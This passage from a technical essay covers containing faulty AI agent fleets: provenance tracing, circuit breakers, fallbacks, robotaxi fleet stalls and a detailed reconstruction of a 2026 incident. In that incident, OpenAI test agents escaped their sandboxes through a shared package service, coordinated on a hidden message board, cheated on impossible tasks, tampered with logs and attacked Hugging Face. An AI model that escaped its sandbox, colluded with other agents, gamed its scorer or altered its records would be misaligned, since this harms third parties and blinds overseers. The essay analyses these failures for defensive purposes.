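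Containment also doesn't undo harm that happened before it took effect. In the smart-home service, seven faulty lamp commands had typically gone through before the late alert. A lamp is easy to switch off again, but *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes an agent that removed a stranger from a waiting list while trying out a booking system and could not restore the person's place. Airlock doesn't remove bad data from agents' memory either, so someone still has to repair the affected agents before they return to work.

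The most serious practical limit is scale. Zhan and colleagues ran a workflow with 63 agents, spread over 16, 32 or 63 sites. Only one of 22 runs was clean, and it was one of the six with 16 sites. The controller usually chose its switches in about half a second, but the central log lagged so far behind that faulty actions went through before the controller had a record of them. Airlock never wrongly declared these faults contained. The researchers' simulator had predicted that every run at 32 sites would be clean, but none of the ten was, which is a reason to be careful with the simulated results above. The researchers suggest dividing the logs among several controllers, but haven't tested this.

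Tracing can also mark too much as tainted, because the graph records everything an agent has seen, whether or not it influenced the agent. In a trial with three commercial coding agents that were revising a document, a reviewer received an outdated version three times, and half of the 22 entries on the agents' shared message board were marked as tainted. An agent that read the outdated text in order to correct it was also marked, so a person would have to clear the repaired work. Some of Airlock's blocks, such as revoking a permission, are permanent, so a false alarm does more harm than it would if Airlock only paused the agent.

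*PropGuard* (2026) also traces how harm spreads between agents. But it checks whether each suspicious agent's state is harmful, and whether the harm came from a message, a tool, the agent's memory or the agent itself, before repairing the affected exchanges. This could spare agents that read a bad message and ignored it. However, PropGuard can only contain errors it recognises, so it might miss a plausible one like the factory's wrong forecast. Airlock would contain that error once somebody raised the alert.

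Only Airlock's designers appear to have published tests of it so far. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* notes that isolation between agents has had less systematic study than attacks by users. It recommends that tests record which boundary failed first and which failed later, and check whether the record of who used what survives when an agent summarises a text. The second check matters for Airlock because it can follow a summary only if the summary passes through a logged channel.

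### Circuit breakers

Ordinary software has long had a simpler way to isolate a failing part. A circuit breaker is a component that sits between a program and a service it calls. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes its three states:

- **Closed.** Requests go through, and the breaker counts recent failures. If there are too many within a set time, it opens.
- **Open.** The breaker rejects every request immediately, so callers don't have to wait for a service that is unlikely to respond.
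- **Half-open.** After a set time, the breaker lets a few requests through. If they succeed, it closes, and if any of them fails, it opens again.

A circuit breaker works well for agents that crash or hang. Suppose 20 worker agents depend on a search agent that has stopped responding, and each waits a minute before timing out. A breaker that opens after five failures immediately rejects the other workers' requests, so they can look for the information elsewhere.

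A breaker offers much less protection against an agent that responds with wrong answers. The forecast of 105,000 units would arrive on time, so the breaker would count it as a success. A designer could have the breaker count events such as failed checks or attempts to exceed a permission, but it would still only block future requests. Finding the agents that have already used a bad answer would still require tracing.

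The half-open state is also a weak test of a language model. If an agent gets 10% of its answers wrong, it has a 73% chance of passing three trial requests. Reducing that chance below 5% would take 29 trials, and somebody would have to know the right answers to check the agent's against.

Operators also have to decide which agents share a breaker. Microsoft warns against using one breaker for several independent providers, because a fault in one could block access to the others. Copies of the same model are not independent, because they share its flaws. If ten copies have separate breakers that each open at the fifth failure, a flaw in the model can cause 50 failures before all ten are open. A shared breaker would open after five, but it would also stop all ten copies if only one had a bad note in its memory. Operators could use both, with a breaker for each agent and a shared one with a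 somewhat higher limit for all the agents that run on the same model.

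## Keeping the fleet working with fewer agents

Isolating a faulty agent leaves its work undone. The rest of the fleet can often continue at a lower level of service, which engineers call graceful degradation. A well-designed fleet has several levels of service between working and failed, the only two states in the *k*-out-of-*N* model described earlier. Its designers decide in advance what those levels are and what triggers a move from one to the next.

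| Level of service | Robots | Software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Same work, fewer agents | Healthy robots take over a failed robot's tasks | Another agent takes over the failed agent's job |
| Less work | A robotaxi company takes some cars off the road before a storm | The orchestrator runs 10 workers instead of 50 |
| Supervised work | A specialist sits behind the wheel | A person approves every payment |
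| Safer work only | Robotaxis stay off freeways | Agents may read and draft but not change anything |
| Simple backup | A basic controller brings the robot to a halt | A fixed rule reorders last month's quantity |
| Orderly stop | Cars pull over and return to the depot in waves | Agents finish or reverse their current step, then pause |

The robotaxi company Waymo has used several of these levels. In November 2026 it paused driverless freeway rides across the US after some of its cars drove into roadworks. It kept its service on surface streets and continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). On 18 November it reduced its San Francisco Bay Area fleet ahead of a storm, then paused the service there at around 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*).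 At least two cars still got stuck on flooded streets, so the pause came slightly late, but reducing the fleet beforehand meant fewer cars were at risk.

### Taking over a failed agent's work

Prorok and colleagues credit Lynne Parker's ALLIANCE, a control architecture from the 1990s, with first solving the problem of one robot's failure undermining a whole team. ALLIANCE has no central planner. Each robot broadcasts what it is doing, keeps a motivation score for every task, and starts a task when its score passes a threshold. The score rises quickly if nobody is doing the task and slowly if a teammate reports working on it, a mechanism Parker called impatience. A second mechanism, acquiescence, makes a robot give up a task that has taken it too long.

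In a simplified example, the threshold is 100, and the score rises by 10 a second for an unclaimed task and by 2 a second for a claimed one. A teammate takes over after 10 seconds if a robot crashes and goes silent, or after 50 seconds if it gets stuck but keeps broadcasting. ALLIANCE can therefore cope with some partial failures without diagnosing them.

Robots can also reassign work by auction. *Swarm Relays* (Varadharajan, St-Onge and colleagues, 2019) describes robots that form a chain to relay radio messages between a ground station and a distant target. Free robots bid for each role according to their distance from it, and the closest one wins. When robots in the chain fail, the others rebuild the broken links. The paper reports tests with up to 100 simulated robots and with 13 real ones. It considers only complete failures, so a robot that garbled messages would keep its place in the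 chain.

Software agents can use the same idea as ALLIANCE by claiming each task for a limited time. If the claim runs out before the agent finishes or shows progress, another agent may take the task. But the first agent may only be slow, and both agents might then pay the same invoice. Each invoice therefore needs a unique reference number that both agents include with the payment, so the payment system can reject the second attempt.

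ALLIANCE also relies on robots sensing whether a task still needs doing. A robot can see that a spill is still on the floor, whatever its teammate reports. A software agent often has only another agent's report that a job is finished, so the fleet needs a separate test of completion. A replacement agent should also receive the original instructions and a log of completed actions, rather than rely on the failed agent's summary, which may contain the error that caused the failure.

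### Replacing a failed leader

Losing a leader can stop a whole team. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms*, Zhu, Oguz and colleagues (2024) designed a swarm in which any robot can take over as leader, because all the robots run the same program. The robots arrange themselves in a tree. Each robot sends what it senses to the robot above it and receives movement instructions in return. The robot at the top, called the brain, sets the goals. If the brain fails, the nearest robot replaces it and pursues the same goals.

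| Swarm | What failed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 real drones and ground robots | One or more robots, permanently | In five trials, the swarm carried on whenever at least one robot of each type still worked |
| 65 simulated robots | Each robot with a probability of 1/3 or 2/3, permanently | The survivors that could still move regrouped in all 100 trials |
| 65 simulated robots | Every robot's vision or radio, for up to 30 seconds | The swarm recovered in every trial and left at most three robots behind |

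These results are impressive because only about 22 of the 65 robots survived on average at the higher failure rate. The losses still depended on where in the tree a robot failed. When a real drone failed, some of the ground robots below it lost contact with the swarm. Simulated swarms of up to 125 robots always assembled in the time allowed, but swarms of 220 to 250 robots failed to do so in about a fifth of the trials.

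All the permanent failures in these tests were shutdowns. Zhu and colleagues didn't test a brain that keeps working but sends bad instructions. That failure would be much more dangerous because the tree would pass the instructions on to every robot.

Starting a new orchestrator for a team of software agents takes seconds, but it starts without the old one's information. Much of an orchestrator's plan may exist only in the text of its conversation, so it should record the plan, the assignments and the completed actions somewhere that survives its failure. The old orchestrator may also have only lost its connection. If it comes back later, the two leaders could give conflicting orders. Distributed databases avoid this by numbering each leader's term, so that workers can reject any instruction with an old number.

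### Falling back to a simple controller

The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple backup that engineers can verify. The complex controller normally runs the machine. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches to the backup before the machine reaches a state from which the backup could not keep it safe.

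As with a geofence, the switch must allow for braking distance and delay. Suppose a delivery robot moves at 2 m/s, its simple controller can brake at 1 m/s², and the monitor checks every half second. The monitor must then switch whenever an obstacle is less than 3 metres away.

A control barrier function corrects individual commands, while Simplex temporarily replaces the whole controller. Engineers need a proof only for the monitor and the simple controller, so the complex controller could be a language model.

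In the invented factory case, the simple controller could be a rule that orders the same quantity as last month whenever the forecast fails a check. The order might be somewhat wrong, but it would not be ten times too large. The rule must not share the forecasting agent's faults, so it should read last month's orders directly from the purchasing records. This approach works for routine decisions about quantities, prices and schedules. But many jobs given to language models have no simple version. For example, no short program can finish a half-written contract. For these jobs, the practical fallback is to restrict what the agent may do.

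Read-only operation is the simplest restriction. The agent can still search records and draft a reply, but the program that checks its requests blocks any changes. The block has to cover writes to shared memory too, and ideally messages to agents that can still act. Otherwise, a read-only forecasting agent could send the purchasing agent a wrong demand figure of 105,000 units.

### When every machine stops safely

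A fallback that is safe for one machine can fail when the whole fleet uses it at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains how this happened during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. That had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions and sent requests faster than staff could answer, so cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

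*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis probably counts these stoppages rather than individual cars, because the whole San Francisco fleet has 800 to 1,000 cars, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026).

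Waymo has declined to disclose how many remote staff it has for each car, but invented numbers can show how such a backlog forms. Suppose there are 900 cars and 50 staff, and each request takes a minute to answer, so the staff can answer 50 requests a minute. If each car asks once an hour, they receive about 15 a minute and cope easily. Now suppose that a power cut makes each car ask after every 10 minutes of driving. If a car then waits $W$ minutes for its answer, the number of requests per minute is 900 divided by $10+W$. The wait grows until the staff can just keep up:

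$$\frac{900}{10+W}=50,\qquad W=8\ \text{minutes}.$$

At any moment, about 400 of the 900 cars are standing still.

The same event overloaded the other human backup, Waymo's hotline for first responders. San Francisco's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* describes one wait of 53 minutes. SFCTA says stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Some robotaxis also blocked each other. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

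Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back in waves. It can now tell the whole fleet about a power cut, so that cars at dark junctions don't need to send a request. This should help with the next power cut but won't help with an event nobody has planned for.

Similarly, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Gioino reports that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours and that China suspended new permits for autonomous vehicles a few weeks later. Police blamed a "system failure" and said nobody was hurt, according to Firstpost. Analysts quoted by TechNode (2026) suggested that a communication or software fault had triggered each car's "safe stop", although investigators had not yet confirmed the cause. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa,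 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*).

Software fleets that fall back on human approval can build up the same kind of queue. If 100 agents each need an approval after every 10 minutes of work, and five reviewers take two minutes per request, each agent waits 30 minutes for each approval. The fleet then does only a quarter of its normal work, and the reviewers are under pressure to approve requests without reading them. Limiting approvals to actions that are hard to undo helps, as does grouping similar requests so that one answer covers many agents. Read-only operation needs no reviewers, so it is a better response when most of the fleet has a problem at once.

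### What spare copies can and cannot do

Another way to keep a service running is to have several agents do the same job and take a majority vote. Suppose three agents each err 10% of the time, independently of one another, and the vote is wrong whenever at least two of them err. The chance of a wrong majority is

$$3(0.1)^2(0.9)+(0.1)^3=0.028,$$

or 2.8%. Now suppose that all three agents rely on an earlier agent, which gives them false information 5% of the time. They will then all be wrong together, so the total becomes

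$$0.05+0.95\times0.028\approx0.077,$$

or about 7.7%. Adding more copies brings the total closer to 5% but never below it.

| Agents voting | Wrong majority, independent errors only | Wrong majority, with a 5% shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 5.3% |

With seven agents, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared error. Checking the earlier agent's output would reduce the risk far more than adding an eighth or ninth vote.

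*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument and also tests a vote. Three models read saved web pages and listed the official hazard statements for nine chemicals, ten times each. GPT-5-mini was right in all 90 runs. Gemini-2.5-Flash was wrong in 7 of 87, and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30 of 90. The vote was wrong once, so it corrected 36 of the 37 individual errors. But it did no better than GPT-5-mini alone, which suggests that a vote should be compared with the best single agent available.

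The one failure happened after a server error removed Gemini's answer. The two remaining models then had to agree, and one of them left out a statement. Losing a voter can make this kind of system much less reliable. If two agents must agree and each errs independently 10% of the time, at least one of them is wrong 19% of the time. A safer rule would send disagreements to a person when only two votes are left. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest human review of disagreements in general, but didn't test it.

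Nine chemicals are too few to rank the models reliably, and the models are well behind the best ones available in late 2026. The experiment also gave every model the correct page, so it didn't measure how often an earlier error misleads all the voters.

A spare robot costs as much as the first one and has to be near where it is needed, while a spare software agent costs almost nothing until it starts work. This makes software fleets easier than robot fleets to keep running through crashes, lost connections and random errors. Spares help much less when the fault is in the model itself, because a fresh copy has the same fault. A backup for that case has to use a different model or data source, or be ordinary code. Even a different model is only a partial remedy, because different models often make the same mistake.

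Robots that run the same software also have this problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they could enter closed freeway lanes and could fail to stay stopped for police hand signals. Since every car in the fleet had these faults, none could serve as a sound replacement for another.

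### Returning to a checkpoint

A software agent can often return to an earlier state, although a robot can't undo a collision. A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's files, memory and progress. If an agent saves one every 10 minutes, reads a false note at 9:14 and raises an alarm at 10:02, its last clean checkpoint is from 9:10, and returning to it loses 52 minutes of work. The newest checkpoint, from 10:00, would bring the false note back.

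Agents that exchange messages can't always roll back separately. Suppose the forecasting agent sends the purchasing agent a figure at 9:30 and later rolls back to 9:10. The purchasing agent must then return to a point before 9:30, and any agent that has used the purchasing agent's work since then must roll back too. If their checkpoints are badly timed, each rollback can force another until the whole fleet is back at the start. Computer scientists call this the domino effect. Agents can avoid it by saving their checkpoints together at agreed times, and a provenance graph shows which agents need to roll back.

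Rollback restores only what the fleet controls. It can't take back a sent email, and an agent that restarts from a checkpoint may send the email again, as LangGraph repeated outside actions in the Airlock tests. So the restored agent needs the log of actions that have already taken effect. The agent may also repeat its original mistake, as restored agents would have done in most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, so somebody has to change the faulty input, plan or model before it tries again.

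### Letting an agent back in

Before a repaired agent returns to normal work, somebody should find the cause of the failure, ideally by reproducing it and showing that it no longer occurs after the repair. The agent should also have clean memory and new credentials, because an attacker may have copied the old ones. It should then start with limited duties, such as read-only work followed by actions that a person approves.

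Waymo's return to the freeways shows how hard the first condition can be to meet. The company paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars had entered construction zones. In July, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), from the US road safety regulator, attributed the defect to cars failing to recognise such zones or giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo made changes and gradually brought the rides back from late July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a construction closure near Burlingame, and six days later California barred its driverless cars from freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's motor vehicle department cited "recurring incursions" despite the corrective actions.

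Returning an agent to work gradually reveals a remaining fault only if its early duties include the conditions that trigger the fault. Thousands of trips on open freeways provide little evidence of how a car handles roadworks. Finding rare faults also takes long trials. An agent that still errs in 1% of jobs has a 37% chance of completing 100 jobs without an error, and that chance falls below 5% only at 299 jobs. Operators under pressure to resume work may not wait that long. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026 also involved an early restart.

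Replacing a single software agent is often easier than readmitting it. The operator can save its memory and logs for the investigation, delete it and start a clean copy, which is rarely an option with a robot. If a false note in the agent's memory caused the failure, the clean copy can start work almost immediately. If the model caused it, every agent that runs on that model has to meet the same three conditions, including those that have never failed.

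## How containment failed in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. Each agent had its own sandbox, and OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet.

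Most of what is known about the incident comes from two reports published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's technical report covers the whole incident and the company's response. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

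### A shared service inside the boundary

All the sandboxes had access to Artifactory, a service that let agents install software packages without going online. But Artifactory itself could reach the internet. Agents could also write files to it, and many of them used the same credential.

On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. It tried to get online through Artifactory and failed, but left a file there. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file and left a note asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found the notes and added their own, turning Artifactory into a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly by using information from the board.

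The boundary failed because each sandbox was closed except for a service that all of them shared. Agents could also influence each other through that service. Removing the shared credential would not have been enough to prevent this, because in July agents exchanged messages using only the access they needed to install packages. A separate package store for each agent would have removed this link between them.

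### Three warnings

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access, but this information didn't reach the people who needed it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled an outage in July were still unaware of the board.

Meanwhile, training began on 11 June for a new, "highly persistent" model, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. That model could read the notes that earlier models had left.

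The second warning was more specific. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged an agent for scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run didn't need to stop. This was a failure of isolation, because responders had found the source of the problem two weeks before the break-in and left it running.

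The third warning came when the agents' heavy traffic crashed Artifactory late on 4 July. Responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control. They took the service offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials. Early the next day, they brought up a rebuilt version that blocked the known flaw and didn't include the shared credential. The rebuild also erased the message board, although that wasn't its purpose.

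### The restart

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC. An agent reached the public internet at 00:06 on 8 July, and agents were leaving each other messages again by 17:00. At 23:00, an agent that didn't know about those messages started what became the main board.

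The restart failed because OpenAI had repaired the service but hadn't addressed why the agents attacked it. Some tasks still had no known solution, the model was still unusually persistent, and the sandboxes still shared a service that could reach the internet. OpenAI also had no test showing that agents would stay inside their sandboxes. Mowshowitz, in *What Happened*, calls it "utterly insane" that OpenAI let the models continue training. Mowshowitz had the benefit of hindsight, but the responders had already identified the board on 27 June, so OpenAI had the information.

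In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson suggests that repeatedly clearing such boards may favour groups of agents that are harder to detect and more persistent, because those groups survive. The return of one board is too little evidence of this. A simpler explanation is that the model had trained while the first board existed, so erasing the notes didn't erase what the model had learned.

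### From one message to an attack

Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that other people had exposed online, and shared them on the board, which spread each agent's discoveries to hundreds of others. The boundary failed again the next day, when agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker process to having administrator access across several groups of servers. They also copied four private code repositories.

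The agents were also poor judges of who could give them orders. One paused because it recognised that its task didn't cover attacking Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Some agents later began to sign their messages cryptographically, but a signature can only show which agent sent an order, not whether that agent was authorised to give it.

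At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators. The researchers suspect that an outside process killed the agents, but don't know why. Nothing in either report suggests that OpenAI deliberately ended the attack. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Ten days to shut everything down

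Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory and raised the alert that led to the shutdown. By then the agents were attacking OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI linked the two cases on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learning that Hugging Face had already replaced some of those credentials.

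| Date | Time since the alert | What OpenAI shut down |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | 5 hours 34 minutes | Began stopping active ExploitGym runs |
| Early on 20 July | About half a day | 311 storage areas used for messages, and 22 administrator accounts that agents had created |
| Later on 20 July | About a day | All new ExploitGym runs, and the sandboxes' access to Artifactory |
| 23 July | 4 days | All known workloads using the persistent model's family |
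| 25 July | 6 days | All training and use of the persistent model and models derived from it |
| 29 July | 10 days | One more saved version from the same family, which was still in light use |

Detection was late, and isolation was slow. Less than three hours after the alert, before anyone began stopping the runs, agents had read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets belonging to OpenAI. Stopping only the persistent model would not have contained the attack, because some of the agents active that day ran on a different model and regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory.

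Quarantining a model can be hard in practice because the operator has to know about every copy, including saved versions that hardly anyone uses, as the version found on 29 July shows. OpenAI has since begun building a tool that can find and stop evaluations by workload, agent type or task.

### Did the behaviour spread, or did the agents share a cause?

The attack may have grown so large because bad behaviour spread from agent to agent. Wijk and colleagues looked at the 533 active agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. They found that over 90% quickly joined it, though some took part only briefly. Participation was about 20% until an agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, and then rose rapidly.

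Such a rapid rise could mean that the behavior spread from agent to agent, but it could also have a common cause. If hundreds of agents already have the same goal, they may all act as soon as one of them finds a way to achieve it. About 95% of the attackers ran on the same persistent model, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

They also had similar tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

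$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47.$$

Agents with impossible tasks usually found the board while looking for a way to cheat. Anderson had suspected this before the two reports came out, and warned that such agents might be unusually easy to influence because the board justified what they were already doing. The 90% figure therefore describes a selected group and can't be used as the chance that an ordinary agent would join an attack after reading such a board.

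The agents' stated reasons also suggest a shared goal. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as seeking access to the program that scored their work, or information about it, and 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 aimed to help other agents. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators had little time to check the classifications.

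Some agents had turned to Hugging Face before the July board existed. On 13 May, an agent in a training run used a publicly exposed credential to search the site for a missing file. OpenAI describes this as the agent's own idea.

Still, a shared goal doesn't fully explain the agents' behaviour. Some agents risked ruining their own task by running experiments to learn something useful to the others. One agent overrode its doubts about the attack partly because its peers were taking part. OpenAI thinks the agents cooperated readily because they had been trained to work in teams. If so, the behaviour spread easily because all the agents had learned the same habit, and the two explanations partly overlap.

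Comparing agents that read the board with agents that didn't would help separate them. Both groups would need the same model, tasks, credentials and methods. Otherwise, the comparison would only show that agents attack more often when someone gives them the means.

| Test | If behaviour spreads | If a common cause is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Show only some agents that their peers are attacking | Those agents attack more often | Both groups attack equally often |
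| Show the board to agents with solvable tasks | Many join | Few join |
| Replace impossible tasks with solvable ones, but leave the board's content unchanged | Many still join | Attacks largely stop |

The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied can't be used for this comparison because OpenAI selected most of them by searching for traces of the main board, so agents that never found it are missing. OpenAI could examine those agents' records to see how many attacked outside systems on their own.

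*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), published in September, reproduced the incident and found that nearly all the agents attempted to cheat. They asked other agents for help much more often when their instructions said they had been trained to collaborate. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) gave agents a task that some could not finish because they lacked a key. When one line of the configuration mentioned a shared board, all 35 agents without a key read other agents' posts, and 11 asked for their key there. In another test, the instructions forbade messages to other workers, but 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway.

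Vaid's experiments, described earlier, come closest to the comparison above because they varied only what agents saw of a teammate's cheating. But those agents were doing coding tasks, not attacking another company.

Most likely, the shared model and impossible tasks made many agents willing to cheat, and the board gave them a common target and the means to attack it. Separating the agents properly would probably have prevented an attack by hundreds of them, but many would still have tried to cheat alone.

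### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the affected research environment. It now requires stronger sandboxes for risky code, with two independent layers of network control so that if one fails, the other should still work. OpenAI has also paused some training, including its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. It is training models to report broken tasks or stop, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

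OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before acting. These monitors weren't running on the July evaluations. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That seems plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans. But OpenAI used its knowledge of this incident to improve the monitors in its investigation, and an unfamiliar failure may be harder to recognise.

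On 27 June, staff had an alert and knew where it came from, so better alerts would not have corrected their decision. A new rule addresses this more directly by expecting responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. On 19 July, a pause at 12:33 would have come about two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. OpenAI is also defining who may stop a run and who may approve a restart.

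In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production setup could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. The setup consists of the instructions and surrounding software that customers' agents normally use. The technical report attributes the result to the ChatGPT version in one passage and to Codex, the company's coding tool, in another. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, so it is hard to tell how many attacks would remain.

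A 100-fold reduction may not be enough for a large fleet. If 5% of 20,000 agents would attack infrastructure under the research setup, the reduction would cut that number from 1,000 to 10. Ten could still be too many, since in July one agent found the Hugging Face credentials that others then used. The production setup also can't replace containment in every test, because OpenAI removes some safeguards to measure what a model can do.

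### Where the two accounts differ

The METR and Redwood investigation was narrower than OpenAI's. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all its data came from 7 July onwards. Its scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure and the company's response, so it provides no independent check on why staff let the June run continue or whether the remedies will work.

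OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts and could remove confidential details from their report. The investigators spent six days at the company and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse the material. They caught several errors in its analysis and expect others remain. The general course of events is well supported, but counts of motives and behaviours are less certain.

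The accounts differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI's technical report emphasises their search for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Many already had the secret string but expected the scorer to reject it because they had obtained it by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI's shorter account largely agrees with Wijk and colleagues.

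A disagreement about tampering with the agents' records matters more for containment. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. Wijk and colleagues found successful tampering in about 7% of the transcripts they received, although every case was a small test. The two reports may be describing different logs. Either way, investigators need a record that agents cannot change.

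Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report quotes almost none of the reasoning of the models or OpenAI's staff. The shorter account does quote the agents, including a few that refused to take part. Neither quotes the staff discussion behind the 27 June decision, which would help improve containment more than further details of the attack would.

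In a later update, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first treated the incident mainly as a security problem. OpenAI now attributes the break-in to models using unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks, and still considers it the most severe such case it has found among its models. The technical report describes the circumstances as rare, but some of them have appeared elsewhere. Anderson notes that the UK AI Security Institute found instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate between separate test runs.
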